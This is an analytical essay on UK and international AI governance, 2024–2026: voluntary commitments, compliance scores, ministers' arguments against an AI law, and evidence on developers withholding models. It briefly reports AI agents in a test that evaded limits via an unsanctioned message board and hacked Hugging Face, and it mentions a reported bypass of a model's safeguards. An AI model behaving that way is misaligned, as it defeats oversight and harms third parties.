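The texts became firmer until May 2024. The Hiroshima code and the Bletchley statement described what a type of organisation ought to do but set no deadline. The Seoul commitments named specific organisations, set a deadline and included a promise to stop in extreme cases. The later texts in the table are weaker, although the OECD framework gave the Hiroshima code an organisation to collect and publish reports.

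Four of the six texts predate January 2025, and the fifth was well under way by then. The UK government (2024) published an overview of the OECD's pilot in October 2024. The G7 had asked for ways to monitor "voluntary application" of the code by organisations "choosing to implement it". The OECD launched the finished framework eighteen days after President Trump took office, but its voluntary design had been set months earlier. Alignment with the new administration therefore cannot explain why these texts were non-binding from the start, though it may explain why nothing firmer followed.

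Earlier alignment with the United States may have mattered more. One paragraph of the Seoul commitments covers the same eight subjects as the White House pledges, in the same order, from testing by people who try to break the model to work on "the world's greatest challenges". Nine of the sixteen Seoul companies had made those pledges in Washington. British and Korean officials may have borrowed the list, or the companies may have offered what they had already agreed to. Either way, the paragraph added little that was new for those nine, and an American administration had settled on voluntary wording first.

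The 2023 texts are also evidence that governments did not see soft rules as the best permanent arrangement. The G7 presented the Hiroshima code as a stopgap, asking companies to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Some governments may have included this wording to reassure critics, with no bill in mind, but a government content with guidance had no need to mention regulation.

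The texts also came to cover a broader range of subjects. Helping to solve the world's problems was one of the eight White House commitments and one of the eleven Hiroshima actions. Four of the ten Dumfries House headings concern progress, the fair sharing of benefits, fulfilling work or education. The Dumfries House text still covers safety. Constantin's summary, *King Charles’s AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI* (2026), describes caution at the frontier as common sense, and ABC News' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) reports that the text mentions "potential existential risks".

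The fall from five points at Seoul to zero at Dumfries House overstates the retreat. A charity published the Dumfries House principles after talks with the companies, so they are weak evidence of what British ministers were willing to ask for. ABC News reports that days earlier Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told a parliamentary committee he wanted world leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in November 2027.

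### The bargaining behind a text

A final text records what all the participants would accept. The United States was a party to both the Hiroshima code and the Bletchley statement, and the developers joined the Bletchley session. If Japan or Canada had asked for a binding duty and been refused, the published wording would be the same. Successive drafts would be much better evidence of motive because they would show who removed what.

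The Dumfries House Principles are even harder to read in this way, because they were drafted in confidential talks. According to Thesis9, the King spoke of robust debate and some disagreement. Someone may have unsuccessfully proposed firmer language, but the ten headings don't show it.

Private arrangements can also be firmer than public ones. Wang and colleagues describe memoranda of understanding that gave the American AI Safety Institute direct access to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A reader would not guess this from the White House pledges alone. A government whose public texts are among the softest could also have firmer private arrangements.

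### What the promises delivered

The best study of compliance covers the White House pledges. Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into thirty yes-or-no questions and answered them for sixteen companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83.3 percent and Apple lowest at 13.3 percent. The first seven signatories averaged 69.0 percent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 44.6 percent.

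The paper also finds that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, scored higher than other companies. This is largely the same finding, because the first seven signatories were the forum's six members plus Inflection.

| Promise | Average score across the sixteen companies |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 100% |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 100% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 92.2% |
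| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34.4% |
| Protect model parameters from theft | 17% |
| Share non-public information with government | 12.5% |

Scores were highest for the promises that took the least effort to keep. Companies have commercial reasons to advertise what their models can do, and all sixteen met the forum requirement by belonging to a consortium run by the American institute. The score for marking AI-generated content is high partly because many of the companies make no audio or image models and passed by default. For protection against theft, the paper's abstract gives an average of 17 percent, but its body gives 22.9 percent. The lower figure fits the individual results, in which eleven companies scored zero, three met two of the three tests, and the remaining two can have met only one each.

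For middle powers, the most relevant item is sharing information with government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point, through their separate memoranda with the American institute. There was no public sign that any of the other fourteen companies had given a government confidential information under the pledge alone. But the companies promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so some may have shared information without disclosing it, and a low score does not necessarily mean a company broke its promise.

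Vague wording made the pledges hard to check. Two of the researchers independently scored every company and agreed in 75.6 percent of cases. They attribute many of their disagreements to the wording of commitments such as a general promise to work on "protecting children".

The evidence on Bletchley is thinner. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* says four major developers agreed at Bletchley to open their models to testing before release. Citing Politico, it adds that three of them had not given the British institute that access by late April 2024. The published statement includes no such commitment from any named company, so the British government had no text to hold the three to.

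The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. Four more companies joined the original sixteen. Twelve of the twenty had published policies, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a research group that studies dangerous abilities in AI models. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* covers the other eight. Six had published no such policy, including Mistral, Inflection and China's Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI on its own devices.

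Only twelve of the twenty companies published frameworks, but they included the companies that mattered most to middle powers. The Future of Life Institute lists 2025 versions for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It is unclear how much the Seoul commitments contributed, because several developers had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. A published framework is also little evidence that the company follows it, and the commitments gave no outside body the job of checking.

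Most companies that pledged to report to the OECD did so. Digital Policy Alert names thirteen that had committed to take part, and all but Amazon appear in the list of first reports in the OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Meta and xAI are also missing from that list of nineteen organisations, which includes at least seven Japanese companies and a preparatory school. Later OECD pages put the first round at 20 or 25 reports, probably because submissions continued to arrive.

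The reports are hard to compare because a frontier developer and a small consultancy answered the same broad questions. According to the OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting*, participants strongly objected to any ranking because it could punish honesty and discourage others from taking part. Their concern is reasonable, since tougher scrutiny may lead to fewer reports if companies can leave without penalty. But without a ranking, the scheme offers little help to a government that wants to know which developer is most careless.

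A second version of the framework appeared on 28 May 2026, with a simpler form and a particular focus on small and medium-sized firms. The OECD (2026) reported that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use it, including OpenAI, Microsoft and, this time, Amazon. Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI were not on the list, though Anthropic and Google had reported in the first round.

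## The reasons British ministers gave, 2024 to 2026

British ministers' reasons are easier to trace than the motives behind a summit text. Labour promised voters a binding law on AI developers in 2024, and its ministers then had to explain why they had not passed one. They delayed the bill, promised a wider one, and then left the wider bill out of their programme. By December 2026 they were arguing against a new law, though two months earlier they had used a cybersecurity bill to ask Parliament for powers over foreign developers.

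### From a manifesto pledge to a short bill

In the spring of 2024, before Labour took office, the Commons science committee told the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. Its chair, Greg Clark, thought regulators were underfunded compared with the big developers, Computer Weekly reported.

In its manifesto for the July 2024 election, Labour went further and promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". After the party won, Keir Starmer's government used softer wording in the King's Speech, which set out its plans for the coming session. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, but their list of planned bills did not include one on AI.

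Ministers had in mind a short bill that would require companies to give AISI their models for testing. They never published a draft, but such a duty would have scored six points for firmness on its verb, addressee and outside checking alone, compared with five for the strongest clause agreed at Seoul. Some developers were already giving AISI models to test voluntarily, so the bill would have changed little for them in practice, except that they could no longer refuse.

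### Two anonymous reasons for the delay

In February 2025 The Guardian reported that the bill had been delayed. Labour sources told the paper that ministers wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration, which had taken office the month before, and did not want to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. Ministers worried about Washington could revive the bill if American policy on AI became stricter, but those worried about attractiveness would watch the companies' plans and might have shelved the bill even under a president friendlier to regulation.

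The report deserves some trust. The sources knew how the bill was progressing, and neither reason flattered the government, which makes invention less likely. But a "Labour source" can be anyone from a minister's adviser to a disappointed backbencher. Someone who wanted the bill had a motive to blame the Americans, because that would embarrass ministers into acting, and anyone responsible for a draft that was not ready had a motive to blame them too. One source also told the paper there were still no firm proposals for the law's contents, which suggests the bill had problems of its own.

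The timing only partly supports the explanation about Washington. Ministers softened their wording in July 2024, when Joe Biden was still president and the American election was months away, so Trump's return cannot explain that step. It may explain why a bill that ministers had expected to introduce soon then stalled.

Later in 2025 ministers promised a wider bill that would cover copyright as well as safety. This may have been a more serious plan or a way to delay legislation. Copyright was the most bitterly contested question in British AI policy, because writers, musicians and film companies wanted payment for work that developers used in training. The wider bill therefore gave much of the creative industry a reason to object, in addition to the handful of companies that had reason to oppose the short bill. A dispute over payment could now delay a clause on dangerous models.

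The King's Speech of 2026 contained no AI bill. In a Lords debate on 4 June, a speaker called for AI principles to be put into law and complained that the copyright question was still being "kicked down the road" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). The speaker also quoted the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, which had called the government's approach "increasingly out of step with public attitudes".

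The remaining plans lapsed in July, when Starmer's government ended and Andy Burnham became prime minister. A new government does not have to explain why it has not revived its predecessor's unfinished bills, so ministers gave no reasons for this last step. Starmer had put growth first and expected AI to supply part of it, according to James Ball (2026), in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, while Burnham began with the cost of living, regional power and social care. Burnham also spread responsibility for technology across government, which may be why the reasons his ministers gave that autumn did not always match.

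### Pressure for a law in the autumn of 2026

In July several OpenAI agents got around the limits of a test by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, and then hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who now chaired the science committee, wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. In the letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents and whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient.

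Others wanted different things from a law. Members of the House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous systems, which *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* (Kelly, 2026) describes as a kill switch. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, was more concerned with discrimination, privacy and redress. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee complained that large developers could pass liability to the businesses using their models, and that the law did not target "those who actually create and shape the systems". A duty to test models for dangerous abilities would have addressed only some of these concerns.

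Ministers at first said little about their reasons. Byrne wrote to Narayan on 16 September about the government's approach to regulation. In his reply a week later, Narayan denied having sent Cabinet colleagues a letter on AI regulation the previous week and enclosed an article he had written for The Times. His denial covered only a letter sent that week, not what ministers may have told each other by other means.

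At Labour's conference, Narayan gave another reason for not legislating. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports him as saying that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that could outmanoeuvre human control. He argued that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He said he would therefore not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

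Lawyers quickly challenged this. John Buyers of the law firm CMS told the news site Tech Policy Press that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Training on unlicensed material can infringe copyright, but the usual consequence is a civil claim from the owner rather than a ban. Gregor Schmid of Taylor Wessing pointed to Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the nearest the British courts have come to testing the question. Getty dropped its claim about training because it accepted there was no evidence the training had happened in Britain.

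The Getty case shows a bigger problem with Narayan's argument. Even if copyright law did stop companies from training frontier models in Britain, they could train them in California and sell them to British customers. A rule against training models in Britain gives ministers no information about foreign models, and it was foreign models that had caused the accidents.

By 12 October Narayan had changed his emphasis. In a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he compared AI policy to the factory inspectorate of 1833. He said Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in the mills, but they had achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The first four inspectors were a modest start on enforcement. He concluded that protection takes expert institutions as well as laws, and presented AISI as one such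 institution.

Narayan's argument is a good one for funding AISI, but a weak one for leaving it without powers. By Narayan's own account, the factory inspectors had laws to enforce. AISI has no such laws, and it relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models, as *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out.

### What the October clause would do

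On the day of the speech, Narayan (2026) also told MPs in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that the government was looking at strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill was already before the House of Lords and dealt with protecting essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. He wrote that ministers wanted to better understand "AI cyber and loss of control risks", including near misses that were going unreported.

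The government tabled its amendment a week later, on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a modest purpose, which is to help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith, a critic of the clause, says it creates much wider powers that would let officials inspect AI companies, test their systems and require developers to test their own models, and let ministers impose sanctions on companies that refused. Both accounts may be accurate, since governments often draft powers more broadly than they intend to use them.

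A foreign developer would come under the law through its customers. Suppose a British electricity company uses an American model to help run its network. The bill covers the company because it provides an essential service. On Smith's reading, the model and its developer could also fall within the bill's scope as a critical supplier, even if the developer is based in San Francisco. The same could happen to a company that released an open-weight model for others to build on.

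The clause would do little by itself, because ministers planned to consult industry and fill in the details through secondary legislation, meaning rules they make later under powers in the main law. A future minister could write demanding rules for frontier developers, write mild ones, or take years to write any. If Smith is right about the sanctions, the clause would still score eight of the ten points for firmness, losing two because no deadline has been announced, so the score is misleading.

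The clause is also limited because it reaches AI companies through the essential services they supply. It would be hard to call a company the supplier of a hospital or power station before anyone there had used its model, so the clause seems poorly suited to testing models before release. If a developer without British offices refused to let inspectors in, the government's main leverage would be the developer's wish to keep British customers.

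Smith objected mainly to the procedure. The government introduced the clause at the last stage when members could make substantial changes, which left perhaps a single day to examine it. The complaint is fair, given the size of the power. The timing also suggests that ministers were in a hurry, since they could have waited for a separate AI bill.

According to Telecompaper, the government also intended to share information abroad under the bill only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan and South Korea are in none of these groups, so a warning that British officials obtained by law might not reach them, although they are two of the governments most likely to join a common demand on developers.

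The clause was not yet law at the end of November. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and four days later Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) described the bill as still going through Parliament.

### The committee's ten gaps

Byrne's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee meanwhile built a case for a much broader law. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by hearing from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Members agreed their report, *Guardrails for growth*, four weeks later and published it on 18 November. The committee was responsible for scrutinising Reynolds's department,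 and seven of its eleven members belonged to the governing party.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The October clause, as Smith and Telecompaper describe it, would close very few of them.

| Gap | What the October clause would add |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | Nothing reported |
| No statutory powers for access to models | Inspection and testing, if the developer supplies an essential service |
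| No independent verification of safety claims | Some, through the same tests |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside the company | Little, because an unreleased model has no customers |
| No safety evidence required before release | Little, for the same reason |
| No mandatory incident reporting | Potentially a lot, depending on later rules |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Sanctions for non-compliance, which may not include a power to halt |
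| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Some control over open-weight developers, but only after release |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Nothing reported |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | Nothing reported |

The committee began its case for statutory access with accountability, arguing that the government, which answers to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts. Under the voluntary system, a company can refuse to share a model with AISI, or share it and then release it even after hearing that AISI considers it unsafe. AISI can't overrule the company because it is not a regulator. Statutory access would only stop companies from withholding models, so the committee also wanted powers to act on what testers found.

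The committee's second argument was that safety rules, often expected to slow growth, would help the economy. It reasoned that Britain would gain from AI only if businesses and the public used it widely, and the committee thought recent accidents had damaged their trust. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how people respond to a law. They may use a convenient product whether or not they trust its maker, as hundreds of millions of people already do with social media.

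The committee accepted that a British law would not be enough. It wanted a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for users, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, alongside targeted rules for known risks. It also acknowledged that firms headquartered in America and China made most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach", which ministers who opposed a law could have cited in their favour.

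### Reynolds's argument and the replies

Prime Minister Andy Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who chair other committees, on 30 November. In the exchange, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he called for "a new conversation about AI" and read from a letter AISI had sent the day before. Its scientists warned that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that nobody knew how far this would go. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) records Burnham's response, a call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

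Six days later, Reynolds argued that Britain should not start with a law of its own. In remarks summarised by EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026), he said Britain depends on the most advanced American systems and should avoid measures that make them harder to obtain, and that a law might mean losing access to them. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports his view that a duty to test before release would be counterproductive, and that having rules but no one to regulate would be as bad as having all the players and no rules. In the meantime, he said, Britain could rely on its sector regulators.

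Few seriously dispute that Britain depends on foreign models, but it is much more doubtful that a law would lead to a loss of access. Reynolds spoke of what would happen "if" developers responded to a law by staying away, and the reports of his television interview mention no company that had threatened to do so. How likely that is depends on how developers have treated countries with firm rules.

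He also seems to have grouped together several proposals with very different consequences. IBTimes UK's *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (2026) reports that he warned against a legal move to slow AI development. Britain could hardly slow development in California, and a company might well avoid a country that tried. Those objections defeat the case for a national pause, but not the case for requiring developers to report accidents within three days.

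Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. This answers the claim that no single country could pass such a law, but not the fear about access. Countries routinely regulate imported products, such as cars and medicines, that their own companies do not make. The committee's admission about jurisdiction is easier to understand given that British law applies more easily to the sale of a model in Britain than to a training run in another country.

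Reynolds was confident in sector regulators, but the human rights committee had already found in September that the laws were "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to coordinate them. A health regulator can tell a hospital how to use a model, and a financial regulator can do the same for a bank, but neither is well placed to check whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon.

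A further difficulty is that these ministers clearly believed British law could bind large foreign technology companies when they wanted it to. In his October speech, Narayan took credit for banning the use of AI to create intimate images of women and girls without their consent, and for a social media ban for under-16s. He was proud of having stood up to "the richest man in the world" and seen the British position upheld.

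Ministers could reply that Britain would lose more if the developer of the best available model left than if a social network did. The network's users would be annoyed and would probably find another, but losing the model could damage research, cybersecurity and every business that had built on it. By arguing from dependence, however, ministers would largely be giving up the separate claim that a single country cannot legislate at all.

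### Which reasons to believe

The reasons in this account came from ministers' public statements, anonymous sources, and critics who inferred them from the government's actions.

| Reason | Source | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| A law could cost Britain access to frontier models | Public statement: Reynolds, December 2026 | Good evidence of the government's position, weak evidence that developers would leave |
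| One country cannot deal with this alone | Public statements: Narayan in October, Reynolds in December | Consistent, but hard to square with the October clause |
| Existing law is enough | Public statements: Narayan on copyright, Reynolds on sector regulators | Low; lawyers and a parliamentary committee disagreed |
| Ministers wanted to align with the Trump administration | Anonymous briefing: Labour sources, February 2025 | Moderate; fits the delay, but not the softer wording of 2024 |
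| Ministers wanted to attract AI companies | Anonymous briefing: the same sources | Moderate; nobody named a company or a project |
| A new regulator could cost AISI its early access | Anonymous briefing: officials, December 2026 | Fairly high; ministers' conduct in October supports it |
| Ministers put American investment ahead of regulation | Critics' inference: Chatham House | Moderate; describes what they did better than why |

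Reynolds admitted on national television that foreign companies could deny Britain an important technology. Ministers do not usually enjoy admitting this, which makes the statement more convincing than the copyright argument, which let Narayan claim that the problem was already solved. The admission is still convenient, because it places the blame abroad and is unlikely to offend the developers whose goodwill AISI needs.

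The officials' fear for AISI is the best-supported reason because there is evidence for it beyond the briefing. Narayan told MPs in October that ministers had spent weeks working with the developers and the American government "to retain access" to models before release. They had reason to worry about losing it again. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) reports that the White House had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models and had only just reversed the decision. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grew.

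The worry about AISI's access was not necessarily decisive, and it cannot explain the earlier delays. It became public only in late 2026, whereas the February 2025 reports concerned alignment and investment. Ministers may have had different reasons for shelving the short bill and for refusing to revive it.

Critics' inferences about ministers' reasons need the most caution. In her September letter, Onwurah also raised a conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research funder. Its chair, Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining in the post. She did not connect this with the missing bill, so the letter doesn't show that AI companies talked ministers out of legislating.

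### Why ministers sought one power and refused another

In October ministers asked for legal powers over AI incidents, and in December Reynolds refused a legal duty to test before release. Fear of annoying developers does not explain both decisions on its own, since it should have led ministers to avoid both measures. The two measures would also burden developers differently. Reporting an accident takes some staff time and may be embarrassing. A compulsory test can delay a launch, and with competitors releasing new models every few months, a delay may cost a developer far more than any fine.

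Britain also had less to gain from the testing duty, because AISI was already testing new models by agreement. Suppose, as in the earlier bargaining example, that full disclosure is worth 1 and losing the models is a loss of 4, and that AISI already receives voluntarily three quarters of what a testing duty would secure. The duty would then add only 0.25 and put 4.75 at risk (the models plus the existing disclosure), so ministers would have to be more than 95 percent sure that developers would comply. If the government receives almost no incident reports at present, a reporting rule would put the same 4.75 at risk for a gain of 1, and ministers would need to be only about 83 percent sure. The figures are invented, but the testing duty would require more certainty than the reporting rule whenever the voluntary arrangement covers testing better than it covers accidents.

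Ministers probably favoured the clause partly because it was convenient. The cyber bill was already in the Lords, so they could use it to respond to a summer of alarming accidents without drafting an AI bill and reopening the argument over copyright. They could also leave the new power unused if developers objected, whereas a duty to test every new frontier model would apply to the next release even if the timing was inconvenient for them.

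The two decisions differ less if Smith has read the clause correctly, because officials could then order a developer to test a model that British essential services already use. Ministers would have accepted compulsory testing in some circumstances and objected only to making it a condition of release. That position would be coherent, but it would leave a gap where Metreweli saw the greatest danger, in models that nobody can withdraw after release.

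The split also matched American policy closely. Trump's task force had announced compulsory reports of security incidents ten days before the British amendment, while the executive order of June had left pre-release access voluntary. This fits the alignment explanation well and the dependence explanation almost as well, since a developer has little reason to leave Britain over a duty it already faces at home. Both explanations also predict that British ministers would drop their objection to compulsory pre-release testing if Washington required it.

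## Whether firm rules cost a country its access to models

According to Constantin, Reynolds warned that Britain could lose access to frontier models if it passed a law. Whether that would happen depends on how developers would respond. Readers can check the warning against eight years of product launches and two occasions in 2026 when Washington itself restricted access.

### How much a middle power would lose

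South Korea's science ministry counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and eight from South Korea, according to Brookings. Eight is a strong result for a country of that size, but notable models are not necessarily frontier models, and Brookings does not rate the Korean models as equal to the best American and Chinese systems. Britain is worse placed, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya says no model available domestically competes with Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the two Anthropic models Washington temporarily withdrew from foreigners in June 2026.

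The gap in spending is wider still. All but the last of these figures come from Brookings.

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, 2026 | Over $700 billion |
| American private investment in AI, 2025 | Nearly $286 billion |
| Reported Chinese private investment in AI, 2025 | $12.4 billion, without much of the state's money |
| EU programme for up to seven large AI computing centres | €30 billion, of which €20 billion is private money the EU hopes to attract |
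| Britain's Sovereign AI Fund | £500 million |

The European programme would equal about 5 percent of what the five American companies expect to spend in one year, and the British fund about 0.1 percent. Much of the American spending, though not all, goes to AI. Domestic projects also tend to run on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese venture building models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia chips. Washington could therefore still restrict its computing power.

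A country that lost access to the American companies' best models could still use open-weight ones. Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said in June 2026 that these might be only five to seven months behind the frontier (Figueiredo, 2026, *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*). That lag would be an annoyance for a firm that uses AI to draft contracts, but it could be dangerous in cybersecurity. The National Cyber Security Centre found that, in eighteen months, the best public models went from almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company network to completing more than half the steps, at about £65 an attempt (cited in University of Surrey, 2026, *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK*).

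Open models also give a country less independence than they seem to. Most come from American and Chinese labs, and CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points out that Europeans get them through American platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face. Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski note in the Surrey white paper that the United States has reportedly considered restricting Chinese open models at home. If it asked its allies to do the same, the US government would control both their main supply of models and their fallback. Still, nobody can take back a model that a country has already downloaded, so a cautious government could keep copies and enough computers to run them.

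### What 375 model releases show

The best evidence on how developers respond to rules is *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 paper from the research centre GovAI. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. They checked whether each model reached the EU and the UK as early as it reached the United States, and when it did not, they used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

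| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | About 26% | About 15% |
| Longest wait for the model then ranked best | 71 days, for a web app only | None |

The researchers found 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for local languages.

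Eleven percent of 375 is about 41 releases and 7 percent is about 26, which add up to close to 68, so the total seems to count a release twice if it was late in both markets. In that case the four companies had 750 chances to launch on time, 375 in each market, and regulation interfered with about one in thirteen.

Data protection law was the main obstacle, especially for models trained on personal data. Models that handle images, sound or live video had more trouble than text-only models. Britain and the EU have broadly the same data protection law, but the EU enforced it more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. Arnal (2025), in *AI at Risk in the EU*, makes a similar point about Meta, which British regulators quickly cleared to train its AI while its European plans stalled. How regulators apply a law can evidently matter as much as its wording, so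 a middle power with a firm rule might lose little access to models if its regulator answers questions promptly.

The one delay to a top-ranked model was also only partial. Europeans waited 71 days for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, which then led the Epoch Capabilities Index, a ranking of models by ability. But Anthropic opened the programming interface in the EU and America at the same time, so European software developers and businesses could build on the model from the first day. Britain never had to wait for a top-ranked model.

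Companies differ in how much they withhold, which makes it less likely that a country would lose "the frontier models" together. The share of releases that Meta held back in the EU was more than twice the average for the four companies. When one developer stays away, its rivals can pick up its customers. If three developers each had a one in five chance of leaving and decided independently, the chance of losing all three would be 0.8 percent. Their decisions would not be fully independent, since they would all be reacting to the same law, but Reynolds's fear would come true only if several competitors gave up the same market at once.

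Delays became rarer over time. GovAI suggests this was because the companies had grown more commercial, with better legal departments and more reason to sell everywhere, and because regulators had clarified the rules. In the first five months of 2026, the four companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in either market. Even so, John Lidiard, one of the researchers, says policymakers should treat delays as one factor when they design AI rules (Markeviciute, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*).

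### How far the study applies to a disclosure law

GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU AI Act had delayed model releases, but the study came too early to test the Act properly. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, so they applied during only the last ten months of the data, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026. Still, developers had known for two years that enforcement was coming, and if they had planned to leave Europe over it, some might have started holding models back by the spring of 2026. The researchers warned that enforcement could create barriers later, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*.

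Public sources also don't reliably show why a company did something. Markeviciute reports that technology companies commonly blame the AI Act, data protection law and the EU's competition rules for digital markets when they hold back products from Europe. GovAI found strong evidence only for data protection law as a cause, though it looked only at language models. A company that wants to weaken a law has a reason to blame it for a delay, and a company's lawyers may advise it not to mention a legal worry that did cause one.

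On GovAI's figures, regulation interfered with one launch in thirteen, but the risk when a law does apply is probably higher, because many of those launches probably raised no legal problem. A heavily dependent government, which needed to be 90 percent sure of compliance in the earlier bargaining example, therefore could not take much reassurance from the more than 92 percent of launches that were unaffected. The study also covers only the EU, which is too large a market for most companies to abandon, and Britain, which had no AI law. It has no data on Japan, South Korea, Canada or Australia, where a developer would give up less revenue by leaving.

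Data protection rules, however, demand more of developers than most disclosure rules would. If a regulator objects to the personal data in a model, the developer may have to retrain the model or change the product, and either can cost more than a small market is worth. Reporting an accident costs far less, and testing before release costs something in between. GovAI's figures therefore probably overstate the risk of losing access because of the incident reporting that British ministers proposed in October 2026, and are less informative about the testing duty that Reynolds rejected.

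### The cut-off of June 2026

GovAI's main figures cover only decisions about market access, and developers made almost all of them. A few weeks after the data end, the American government caused a far larger loss of access than any of those decisions had.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company would not sell it to the public. By the start of June, the partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries would join. The countries included Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia, according to The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had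 reported the day before that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would also get the model.

Anthropic chose the organisations and set the security conditions, so no government gained any rights. Many of the organisations were companies or charities that maintain widely used software.

Soon afterwards Anthropic launched Mythos 5 for approved partners and Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, for the public. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the previous weeks. On 12 June, ten days after the Glasswing announcement, Anthropic received an export control order requiring it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. It had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

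The US government believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* says Washington had never used such an order against an AI company.

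British hospitals, financial firms and government researchers that had built Fable into their work lost it without warning, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. Legion, a legal software start-up, went to court on 23 June because its programmers in Canada had lost access, SC Magazine UK reports. But Anthropic's other models kept working, as did its competitors'. Users lost the two newest models from one company, much less than a country would lose if the American developers left.

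The US government eased its restrictions in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to selected organisations, all of them American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the order. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce.

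According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had to agree to look for security risks, work with the US government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity to it. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the power to reimpose the controls. In under three weeks, the government had obtained promises about reporting that middle powers had only invited labs to make, and Anthropic had not left the country. Other governments could not expect the same result, because a company can leave a foreign market much more easily than its home country.

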